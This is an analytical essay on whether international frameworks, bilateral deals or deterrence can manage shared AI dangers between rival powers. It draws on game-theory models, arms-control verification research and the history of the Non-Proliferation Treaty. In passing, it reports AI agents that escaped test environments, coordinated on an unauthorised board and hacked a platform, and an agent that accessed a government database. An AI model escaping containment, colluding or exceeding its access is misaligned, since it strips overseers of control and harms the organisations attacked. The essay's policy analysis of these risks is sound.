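# The Role of International Frameworks When Rival Powers Share Threats and Compete over AI

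## What the question is and why it is disputed

An international framework is a standing arrangement among several states, such as a treaty, an international body, a group of supplier countries or a regular forum. Governments use frameworks to handle dangers that cross borders. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a hard case because the United States and China, the two leading states in the technology, share some of its dangers while each tries to get ahead of the other. It is an open question how much frameworks can do given that rivalry, and how much the two governments could settle between themselves through direct deals or the threat of retaliation.

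A "shared external threat" is a danger to all the rival states that does not come from any of their governments, such as terrorists, criminals, accidents or AI beyond human control. "Internal competition" is the contest among these states for power and technological lead. "Internal" here means among the threatened states, not between political parties or companies within one country.

Both the shared threat and the competition were visible in the autumn of 2026. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts said that AI-fueled terrorist attacks could endanger the United States or China, but that both governments treat AI as a key field of economic and military competition. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military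 AI* (2026) noted that the United States was strengthening its ban on Chinese companies at the same time.

### The dangers that rivals share

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, separates risks from malicious use, risks from malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Its chapter on malfunctions covers both unreliable systems and loss of control. For relations between rivals, it makes sense to separate accidents from loss of control, because a state can clean up after most accidents at home but could not count on containing a system that acts against its makers' wishes.

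The evidence is firmest for misuse, in which criminals or terrorists use AI to do harm. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers use software originally designed for security testing, which lets an AI agent (a system that carries out a chain of tasks with little human help) search a network for weak points by itself. They combine it with illegally resold access to commercial models or with cheap open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

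However, according to the same NCSC post, none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new, and the agency thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. If that is right, each state can deal with much of today's misuse at home, without a treaty.

An accident is unintended harm that people can still stop. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had accessed a government health statistics database, a case included in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Broader counts are hard to interpret. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, based on an incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly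 rich countries. Those totals mix accidents with privacy violations and other harms, and because the monitor relies on news reports, growing press interest in AI also raises the count.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its operators did not want and they cannot readily stop it. The closest thing to a real case came in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's summary of an account by the UN's scientific panel on AI. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, told the UN Security Council in September that AI working independently of human control is a danger "none can contain alone", as quoted in The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*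 (2026). The July episode is good evidence that agents can leave a test environment and act together outside it, but much weaker evidence for the more serious fear that people might be unable to regain control.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026) reaches a similar ranking. It concludes that misuse, false information and failures in critical systems already cause considerable harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. The Conference is based in Beijing, and its AI safety programme has co-leads from Beijing and Cambridge. The study leaves out military AI, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in rivalry between powers.

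Experts are more alarmed about AI than the record of past incidents would suggest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists, and their estimated chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks stayed above 10% even assuming pragmatic countermeasures. These estimates are judgements about unprecedented events, so nobody can yet check them against outcomes.

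### Forms of arrangement

A universal treaty or body is open to every state. The UN now has two universal arrangements for AI: the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where all countries can speak, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gives them shared evidence.

A limited-membership group admits only chosen states, usually allies or suppliers of a technology. One example is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States launched in 2024 to link government bodies that test AI models. Another is an export control regime, in which states agree which goods and technologies to keep from others. The rival is often not a member of such a group, and sometimes the group's purpose is to exclude it.

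A bilateral channel is a direct arrangement between two governments. The current example is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Washington and Beijing agreed to hold, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, whereas the term usually refers to a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human.

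The Center on International Cooperation saw all these forms in a single week of September 2026: groups of states with similar views, a limited bargain between the United States and China about AI incidents, and the new UN bodies, where the other efforts might one day come together.

Deterrence differs from all of them because it needs no agreement. A government holds back because it expects its rival to punish the forbidden step or make it fail. Each side must notice what the other is doing and believe that the other would act. A threat of retaliation can restrain a government, and may push it to police its own companies and criminals, but it has no effect on a software fault or an AI system that has escaped its operators' control.

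### Four jobs for a framework

A framework can be useful to rivals in four ways:

- Its members can fix rules, as in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most of its parties from acquiring nuclear weapons.
- They can share information, for example by reporting a near miss with an AI agent so that other countries can guard against the same failure.
- They can verify, for example by checking a data centre's records to see whether a company that promised to pause the training of a model has really done so.
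- They can bring in third countries, as the UN did in July 2026 with the first Global Dialogue, where 111 of the participating countries had never before joined a discussion on AI.

The last figure comes from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres has asked for all four. In a speech to the Security Council on 24 November, reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he called for common baselines for the most capable systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also praised the scientific panel for giving all countries the same evidence and the Global Dialogue for giving each of them a voice.

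Rules and verification depend on each other. A company or country that slows down alone loses ground, so it wants its competitors to slow down too, and it wants to be able to check that they have. ABC News reported that when Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he warned in the same statement that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres said that voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" will not solve the problem. Yet verification is also the job that rivals find hardest to accept, because of the transparency-security trade-off: an inspection good enough to catch cheating may expose what a state needs to keep secret, such as the design of a model or its military uses.

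Sharing information requires less of a government, though few governments seem ready for it. The World Internet Conference examined public records on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. At most seven of them (fewer than 30%) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The researchers warn against applying this result to countries outside the sample. Still, a government that does not collect such reports at home has little to share with others.

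Third countries matter for practical reasons as well as for fairness. Attackers can work from anywhere, and companies sell the leading models worldwide. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants every sale to include a "kill switch", a right for the buyer to cut off a model in an emergency. A deal between the United States and China would not give buyers that right unless the two governments chose to include it.

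Two rival governments can agree on rules, exchange information and even inspect each other without anyone else present. Evidence for a framework's value in those three jobs therefore has to show that it does them better than a bilateral channel would. The fourth job, bringing in third countries, is the only one that two rivals cannot do by themselves.

### Three answers

One answer is that the great powers will settle matters directly or by deterrence. The Trump administration is the clearest proponent of settling them directly. At the UN in September 2026, the president dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" that his country "totally rejects" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The next day, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift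 toward global governance". But the administration was willing to talk to Beijing.

The argument for this position is serious. Guterres himself says that two countries and a few companies hold most of the capacity to turn AI into a weapon, so a bargain between those two countries would cover a large part of the danger. Two parties can also usually bargain faster than 190. But a country can reject a global body without relying on deterrence. Trump's stated aim is to keep the lead, and a lead deters a rival only if the rival knows what it must not do.

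Others expect international frameworks to keep only a few limited roles. No one person champions this view, but Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, comes close. She told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but that their faith in AI as a means of competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Analysts in the same article thought modest steps possible. They were discussing the two governments, but the same reasoning applies to wider bodies, where rivals will accept tasks that barely affect their position in the race and refuse the rest. Russia also favors a narrow role, but out of concern for sovereignty. Its deputy ambassador told the Security Council that each state should decide nationally how to keep AI under human control and that international dialogue should rest on consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*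 (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report from the meeting.

Guterres holds the third answer, that only broad frameworks can meet the danger. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, he called for talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. It would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford to apply these measures. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants member states to develop it within a year. The argument is that AI crosses the borders where national rules stop. The World Internet Conference made the same case in 2025 for a system centred on the UN. China is at least "not opposed" to oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed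 for AI?* (2026), though that is some way short of agreeing to admit inspectors.

Supporters of broad frameworks also disagree about how to establish them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a plan in stages. The United States would begin by making limited disclosures, tracking AI chips and researching verification. The United States, China and other countries would then make commitments, with a formal agreement only at the end. The early steps look much like what the other two camps would accept anyway.

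### Whether the threat is external at all

Many of the people involved see the other side's AI as the main threat, whereas the discussion so far has assumed a danger from outside the rivalry. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September 2026. Amodei worried that a lead by Chinese companies would create a "significant national security risk". Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, places AI at the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen", a contest between a rising power and an established one. The quotation appears in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a paper that argues against goading Beijing into such a contest.

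The Chinese side of this is harder to document, and the complaints in the available texts are more about American policy than American models. The 2025 World Internet Conference study, written largely by Chinese institutes, accuses "some countries" of using export controls and technological blockades to seek strategic advantage, and argues that this zero-sum outlook weakens the collective response to AI's risks.

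Even what looks like a clear external threat may come from a rival. Martin notes an FBI warning that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, so a government that finds the tool in its networks may not know whether the intruder is a gang, which its rival could help it fight, or the rival itself. Competition can also create danger by itself, because a developer that takes precautions falls behind one that does not. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, specialists put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from competitive dynamics and from governance failures at 14 to 17% if nothing changes.

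Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, a co-lead of the World Internet Conference's programme, has raised the opposite doubt. He has argued that the United States and China are not really in a race, and that American companies have used talk of one to attract money and resist regulation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports his view, which has since become harder to hold. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that a global race to build the most capable models was already under way and that France intended to take part.

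Which precedents are relevant also depends on the premise. If a government fears criminals or runaway AI most, it can learn from cases where enemies worked together against a common danger. The history of arms control is more useful to a government that fears its rival's AI most, because there the parties threatened each other and each wanted proof that the other had kept its word.

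## What theory predicts when rivals face a common danger

Political scientists use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to analyse both dangers from outsiders and dangers from a rival. Their conclusions depend heavily on the numbers they put in.

### When an agreement is worth having

Suppose two rival states each hold a dangerous capability, such as weapons technology or a powerful hacking tool, and could pass it to friendly governments. A state that does so gains 3 units of money or influence. But those governments are careless, and some of what they receive ends up with criminals or terrorists, so every transfer does 2 units of harm to each rival, including the one that made it.

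If both states withhold the capability, each scores 0. If one spreads it alone, that state scores 3 − 2 = +1 and its rival scores −2. If both spread it, each gains 3 but suffers the harm twice, for a score of −1.

| | State B withholds | State B spreads |
|---|---|---|
| State A withholds | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −2, B: +1 |
| State A spreads | A: +1, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −1 |

A state does better by spreading whether its rival holds back (+1 rather than 0) or spreads too (−1 rather than −2). Both therefore spread and get −1, although each would have got 0 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a Prisoners' Dilemma.

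If a is the private gain and c is the harm, a state will spread whenever a is larger than c. When both spread, each gains a but suffers 2c, so both regret the result if c is larger than a/2. A framework for restraint is therefore useful only when c lies between a/2 and a, which in the example means between 1.5 and 3. Above 3, each state withholds out of self-interest without an agreement, and below 1.5, neither wants an agreement because both prefer the outcome where both spread.

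The gravest shared dangers are therefore not necessarily the best cases for a treaty. A government that was sure an AI system would ruin its own country would have enough reason to contain it without one. But governments act on the harm they expect, and they can be wrong. Shared evidence can therefore change their behaviour even when they won't accept rules. If a scientific panel persuaded both rivals that the harm was 3.5 rather than 2, both would stop spreading the system without promising anything.

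### What inspection is worth

Rivals who meet only once have no way to punish cheating. Suppose they play repeatedly, and each round counts 0.8 times as much as the one before. They agree to withhold, and if either catches the other cheating, both permanently go back to spreading. Until the cheating is caught, the victim feels the harm but cannot trace it to its rival.

A side that cheats gets +1 in each round until its rival finds out and −1 in every round after that, with each round counting 0.8 times as much as the one before. Its total is −3 if the rival finds out after one round, −1.4 after two, −0.12 after three, and +0.90 after four. Keeping the agreement is worth 0, so cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for at least four rounds. In general, cheating brings no gain if 0.8 raised to the power of the number of rounds before discovery is at least 0.5. That value is 0.512 for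 three rounds and 0.41 for four.

Inspection therefore helps only if it shortens the delay enough to keep the agreement from collapsing. Cutting the delay from four rounds to three does this and is worth 5 to each state, the total loss from spreading forever. A cut from seven rounds to five has no value because the agreement still collapses.

Rivals can rely on weaker inspection when the common danger is greater. The figure of 0.5 comes from (a − c)/c, which falls as the harm rises. If the harm is 2.5, the figure drops to 0.2 and the agreement survives a delay of seven rounds in discovery. If the harm is 1.6, it rises to 0.875 and the agreement fails even when discovery takes a single round.

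The argument depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the threat of permanent punishment is believable. Punishment also hurts the state that inflicts it, so after a few bad rounds both sides would like to forgive and start again, and a cheat who expects forgiveness has less to fear. The second is that the contest goes on. Some theorists drop this assumption, including Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), who model states that can invest in a technology to eliminate their rival in *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*. If the contest in the example had a one in five chance each round of ending for good, with nothing afterwards counting, the weight on the next round would fall from 0.8 to 0.64, and the tolerable delay would shrink from three rounds to one. Governments that expect AI to settle the rivalry soon would therefore need very fast inspection.

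A long future can also delay agreement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled states that first bargain over which deal to adopt and then play a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma to enforce it. When states care a lot about the future, a deal is easier to enforce, but each state also has more reason to hold out for better terms because it will live with them for longer. A durable international regime can delay agreement for the same reason. The problem doesn't arise in the example because there is only one possible deal, which treats both sides alike.

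### When rivals care who gains more

The discussion so far has assumed that each state considers only its own gains. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco argued that states also consider their partners' gains, because a partner may become an enemy and use those gains against them. John Mearsheimer was more pessimistic in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), arguing that worries about cheating and relative gains both limit cooperation, and that institutions mostly reflect the interests of the strongest states and have little effect of their own.

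To put this into the example, let each state subtract r times its rival's score from its own. Grieco's formula instead subtracts k times the rival's lead, which is equivalent when r equals k/(1 + k). A state that cheats alone now counts its rival's loss as well as its own gain, so it values the round at 1 + 2r. Mutual spreading is also less bad for each state, at −1 + r, because its rival loses too.

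If discovery takes one round, restraint holds only when the weight on the next round is at least (1 + 2r)/(2 + r). This threshold is 0.5 when r is 0 and 0.8 when r is 0.5. The weight in the example is also 0.8, so at an r of 0.5 the agreement just holds, and any further delay would end it. When r is 1, the threshold is 1, so no state that discounts the future at all will keep the agreement. At the example's weight, raising r from 0 to just 0.1 cuts the longest tolerable delay from three rounds to two.

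A common danger does less to unite rivals that care about their relative position. A harm that falls equally on both sides does not change who is ahead, so these states partly ignore it. With an r of 0.5, each unit of shared harm counts as half a unit, and the harm must exceed 6, not 3, before a state holds back on its own. Concern for relative gains therefore widens the range in which an agreement would help, but also makes the agreement harder to keep.

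Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation most when there are only two states. When there are many, a state that refuses a deal with one of them may fall behind the others who do make deals. His argument gives more reason to expect cooperation in trade among a dozen comparable economies than in AI, where two countries are far ahead of the rest.

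Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) assumes states that care only about their own welfare but can go to war. When a state could use a lead to conquer its rival without suffering much in the war, the rival refuses deals that would give it the lead. When war would hurt the attacker too much, the same states cooperate. On this view, r depends on what a lead allows a state to do and is not a fixed preference. It is high for someone who expects the winner in AI to dominate everyone else, and low for someone who expects AI to spread like electricity.

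Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin, in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995), accepted that relative gains sometimes matter and said that institutions become more useful when they do. States often hesitate to cooperate because they do not know who will gain more, and an institution can give them that information or help them adjust the terms. Better information would reassure two rivals who wrongly suspect that a deal is lopsided, but it would confirm their fears if they are right.

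Powell's reply seems the most useful of the three because it ties r to something researchers can investigate. But nobody can observe r directly, so an analyst can always explain a failed deal afterwards by saying that r must have been high.

### Collusion between superpowers

The United States and the Soviet Union played a real version of the game during the Cold War, when each could help its clients acquire nuclear weapons. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) uses a game-theoretic model to explain why both came to oppose such help. It combines two older accounts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In one, the treaty was a grand bargain in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for peaceful nuclear help and a promise of eventual disarmament. In the other, it was a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else.

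In their model, most states comply willingly because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one in which they and their neighbours all have the weapons. A few want the weapons regardless, and somebody has to coerce them. A superpower that did this alone would bear the whole burden, and its rival could exploit the quarrel, for instance by courting the state under pressure. The two must therefore act together. They can manage this only if most other states comply willingly, leaving few to coerce, so the framework and the rivals' private deal depend on each other.

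The timing fits the example reasonably well. According to Coe and Vaynman, each superpower saw advantages in letting some of its clients have nuclear weapons until well into the 1960s. Then France, in NATO, and China, in the Soviet camp, became harder to manage after acquiring nuclear weapons. In the terms above, both superpowers raised their estimate of c until mutual restraint looked better than mutual spreading. Coe and Vaynman also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted to states that stayed out of the treaty or broke it. They found that these reactions matched their theory, and concluded that the regime had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

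Historians were less sure. In *Article Review Forum 68*, which Thomas Maddux introduced in 2017, Leopoldo Nuti accepted that the superpowers colluded but disputed why. He put more weight on the Soviet Union's nuclear parity with the United States, which made both sides want to stabilise Europe, and on Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany. He also noted that Moscow disliked India's criticism of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967 and 1968, when that criticism might have encouraged the Germans. Yet Moscow did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974, when India was a useful counterweight to China. The harm depended on which client was getting the weapon, so a single value cannot capture it. Elisabeth Roehrlich asked how earlier joint work, such as the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency in the 1950s, fits an account in which collusion begins in the 1960s.

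Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, noted that the model assumes two superpowers and asked whether a rising China would want to collude as the Soviet Union had. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, has since taken a pessimistic view, arguing in a January 2026 brief that competition among the United States, Russia and China is eroding the cooperation on which the non-proliferation regime depends. Such collusion seems to require rivals to keep one issue separate from their other disputes, and the model does not explain when they can.

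### The price of being watched

Rivals are reluctant to accept inspections, even though discovering cheating quickly is valuable. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this reluctance to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who can confirm that a state is not cheating also see other things, which can make that state less secure. The usual explanation for arms races, that each side fears secret cheating, does not account for the reluctance, because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting the other side look.

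In the model, one state may arm secretly while a second state watches, makes it offers, and can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. In each period the first state decides whether to open itself to inspection and whether to invest in arms. Investment only sometimes succeeds, so the second state has a chance to notice before the new weapons exist. Openness raises that chance. It may also improve the second state's prospects in a war, and the main result depends on this effect.

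Sometimes spies and satellites are good enough, and the rivals can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspectors. The condition for it is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here k is the cost of trying to arm, λ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watcher notices a failed attempt. G is how much better off the first state would be armed than punished, S is the total value the two sides save by having a deal, and δ is the weight on the next period. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. Faster or more valuable arming raises the right side, so the watcher must be more likely to notice a failed attempt.

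When rivals cannot monitor each other well enough from outside, they need an open deal with inspectors or other cooperation. The inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned to attack or race ahead. If deterring cheating requires more access than that limit allows, no deal is possible. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, there would be no upper limit, and a deal would always be possible, even over a weapon that would decide a war and however tempting it was to cheat.

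Both limits appear in the example. The agreement lasts only if inspections expose cheating within three rounds. A state that walks out openly gets +1 now and −1 in every later round, a total of −3, so it stays only if the secrets its inspectors have gathered are worth less than 3 to it. If the only inspections that are fast enough give away secrets worth 4, the rivals go back to spreading, although both know this leaves them worse off.

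Iraq after the Gulf War is the most vivid of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. To confirm the suspension, inspectors had to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the security organisation that concealed the programmes and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind, and on captured tapes Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

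The Iraq case supports the mechanism better than it supports the model. In the model, both sides know how severe the trade-off is, but American officials did not, and they took Iraq's refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman also believe that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off. This assumes that Washington cared mainly about weapons, which is hard to reconcile with its long effort to remove the regime.

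Coe and Vaynman also examined the naval treaties between the world wars and the superpower negotiations of the Cold War, and they show in an appendix that their main results hold when both sides can arm. The arms races in their three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases were therefore important, but the trade-off did not necessarily cause 40% of all arming. Negotiators on both sides also had other reasons to reject agreements.

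One proposed remedy is for a third party to inspect everything and report only whether the state has complied, which an international body could do better than two rivals alone. In principle, this removes the trade-off between proving compliance and revealing secrets, but each side must believe that the monitor is impartial and that the other side has not planted spies in it, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. Better satellites and sensors also help, because they let a state watch from outside.

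### Technologies that look civilian

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make the trade-off worst. Almost every military technology has civilian relatives, so being dual use explains little by itself. They instead separate two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when they cannot tell the two versions apart, and a close look exposes more when the technology is widely used.

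They applied this to 24 technologies, some of which changed over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including intercontinental missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships and artillery. Agreements rely on intelligence or restricted inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreement possible with close inspection | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, satellites since 1970, biotechnology since 1953. Almost no agreements |

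Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". The only agreement in it is the Biological Weapons Convention, which they consider flawed because nobody can properly verify compliance.

The same nuclear plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so only close inspection can show which it is doing. Such inspection can work because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. An inspector who learns everything about one plant still learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

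Space technology moved into the dead zone during the Cold War. Early satellites did a few distinct jobs, and American intelligence could tell which ones might carry weapons. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans answered that the shuttle was civilian but could not devise a way to prove it. Two rounds of talks in the 1980s also failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration reported that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections would require disclosures that carried an unacceptable risk.

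The effect of the technology itself is harder to separate from the effect of how well it can be monitored. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missiles in the early 1970s. Two papers, both co-written by Jane Vaynman, explain the change differently. Coe and Vaynman credit satellite surveillance, which had improved in between. Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because the Soviets had moved the missiles into silos while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open launch pads. Both changes happened at about the same time, and either could explain the outcome.

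Vaynman and Volpe conclude that controls on military AI face "insurmountable challenges". They argue that military and civilian systems will look the same from outside, that any difference will lie deep in the software, and that access to it would expose secrets across the armed forces and the economy. The argument is plausible, but their data do not test it, because they left out technologies that only enable or improve other weapons, reasoning that states gain little from limiting them, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. Their conclusion about AI therefore rests on the logic of the theory and on comparison with five cases. It also concerns possession, and a promise to report an escaped agent, or not to pass a model to terrorists, would need different evidence.

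States could limit how others use a technology without limiting who has it. Enforcing a ban on AI-run attacks on power grids, for example, would require proof of who carried out an attack, but no one would have to let others inspect their models. The weakness of this approach is that states would discover a violation only after the damage was done.

### Does a common enemy bring peace?

*War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside* (Münster and Staal, 2011) formally models the old idea that an outside enemy unites a quarrelling group. In the model, people belong to groups of equal size, and each person divides one unit of effort among production, fighting other groups and fighting members of their own group. Each group first decides together how much effort its members must put into the outside conflict. Individuals then split the rest between producing and fighting one another for a larger share.

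In equilibrium, every group puts so much effort into fighting other groups that no internal fighting remains. Suppose there are two groups of two people, output equals the effort put into production, and the internal contest is moderately decisive. Each group has four units of effort. If a group uses one unit to fight the other group, two go to production and one to internal fighting. If it uses two, the internal fighting stops and production stays at two. The extra outside fighting doesn't reduce the group's output and may win it a larger share, so each group chooses it. Both groups then have internal peace, but each produces only half of the four units it could have produced with no fighting at all.

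The result depends on the groups deciding their outside effort together and holding every member to it. Rival states have no authority above them to enforce such a decision. Münster and Staal also let individuals decide for themselves and found the same outcome under a wide range of conditions. The exception is that members fight among themselves when they have a lot to win from one another, comparatively little to win outside, and institutions too weak to enforce a joint effort. The United States and China look much more like this exception.

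This model also fits terrorists and runaway AI poorly. In the model, an outside group reduces quarrels by using up effort that people would otherwise spend on them, and the group has output worth taking. A small team that tracks AI-assisted criminals diverts almost no effort from a country's rivalry with its competitor. If a shared threat does calm the competition between two great powers, it must do so some other way, for instance by raising the harm that each expects from its own recklessness.

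### Races to build AI

The same tension between private gain and shared harm exists inside each country. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares forms of technology governance and seeks to identify the weaknesses of each. It is a classification, not a mathematical model of a race, but its central claim fits the game. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that governance below the national level reduces some risks but is not enough when the rewards for a harmful act outweigh the disapproval it brings. They open with a small drug company in North Carolina whose researchers used AI to look for toxic molecules. Within hours the researchers had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software predicted to be far more toxic. A company can do this with ordinary equipment, and it bears only a small part of any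 harm that follows. A national government can change the company's incentives by law, but a government that restrains its own companies while its rival does not is in the position of the state that withholds alone and scores −2.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model in which several teams race to finish a powerful AI first. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. Disaster is more likely when there are more teams, and when enmity is greater, meaning that a team minds a rival's victory almost as much as a catastrophe. Surprisingly, the danger can also grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own, because a team in a close race can see that it needs to cut corners.

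A framework's effect therefore depends partly on what kind of information its members share. Reports of accidents and near misses raise the harm everyone expects, which favours restraint. Reports of each side's progress may speed up the race. The finding assumes that the first team to finish wins everything and that nobody can check a rival's precautions. If the teams could check precautions and punish carelessness, the repeated game would apply again, and whether restraint held would depend on how long carelessness went undiscovered.

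In all of these models, the analyst chooses values for the gain, the harm and the weight on the future. Nobody has measured these values for AI, and the two governments may not agree on them. Whether a government puts the harm from a spreading AI capability at 1, 2 or 4 depends on what its leaders believe. Leaders have sometimes changed their minds quickly, as the leaders of both superpowers did about nuclear-armed allies in the 1960s.

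## Case histories of rivals acting together against a common danger

Washington and Moscow have worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons, smallpox, nuclear accidents, Syria's chemical arsenal and nuclear terrorism. The important questions in each case are who began the effort, what a wider framework added to a deal between the two countries, and whether the work survived when relations worsened.

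### The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ireland, a small neutral state, began the diplomacy that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It proposed a resolution to the UN General Assembly in October 1958, and the Assembly adopted it unanimously three years later, according to *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020).

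The United States and the Soviet Union had each chosen to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, but by about 1960 that restraint was weakening. Selezneva's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025) notes that the Soviet Union had promised to help China get the bomb. The United States proposed a Multilateral Force, a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries, which would give West Germany a part in nuclear decisions without control of the weapons. According to the Wilson Center's *If one tightens the screw to the limit*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was ready to accept the fleet in 1963, but East Germany and Poland objected. After that, the Soviet Union refused any treaty that allowed it.

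Between 1964 and 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union privately reached a bargain that, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), opened the way to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States dropped its plan for a NATO nuclear fleet and accepted a ban on giving anyone nuclear weapons or control over them. It kept the right to station its own weapons in allied countries and to plan their use with NATO. In August 1967 the two sides presented identical draft treaties to a disarmament committee in Geneva, with the article on inspection left blank.

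A promise by two governments not to hand over nuclear weapons could not stop Sweden, India or Japan from building their own. Washington and Moscow needed other countries to sign, and those countries wanted concessions in return. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) describes how, over the next ten months, the two governments worked with allies and with non-aligned countries such as Mexico, and added inspections and a promise of disarmament talks. In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *The United States, the Soviet Union, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, historian Jonathan Hunt similarly argues that Soviet cooperation was necessary but insufficient, because the treaty also depended on America's alliances and on UN security arrangements in newly independent regions.

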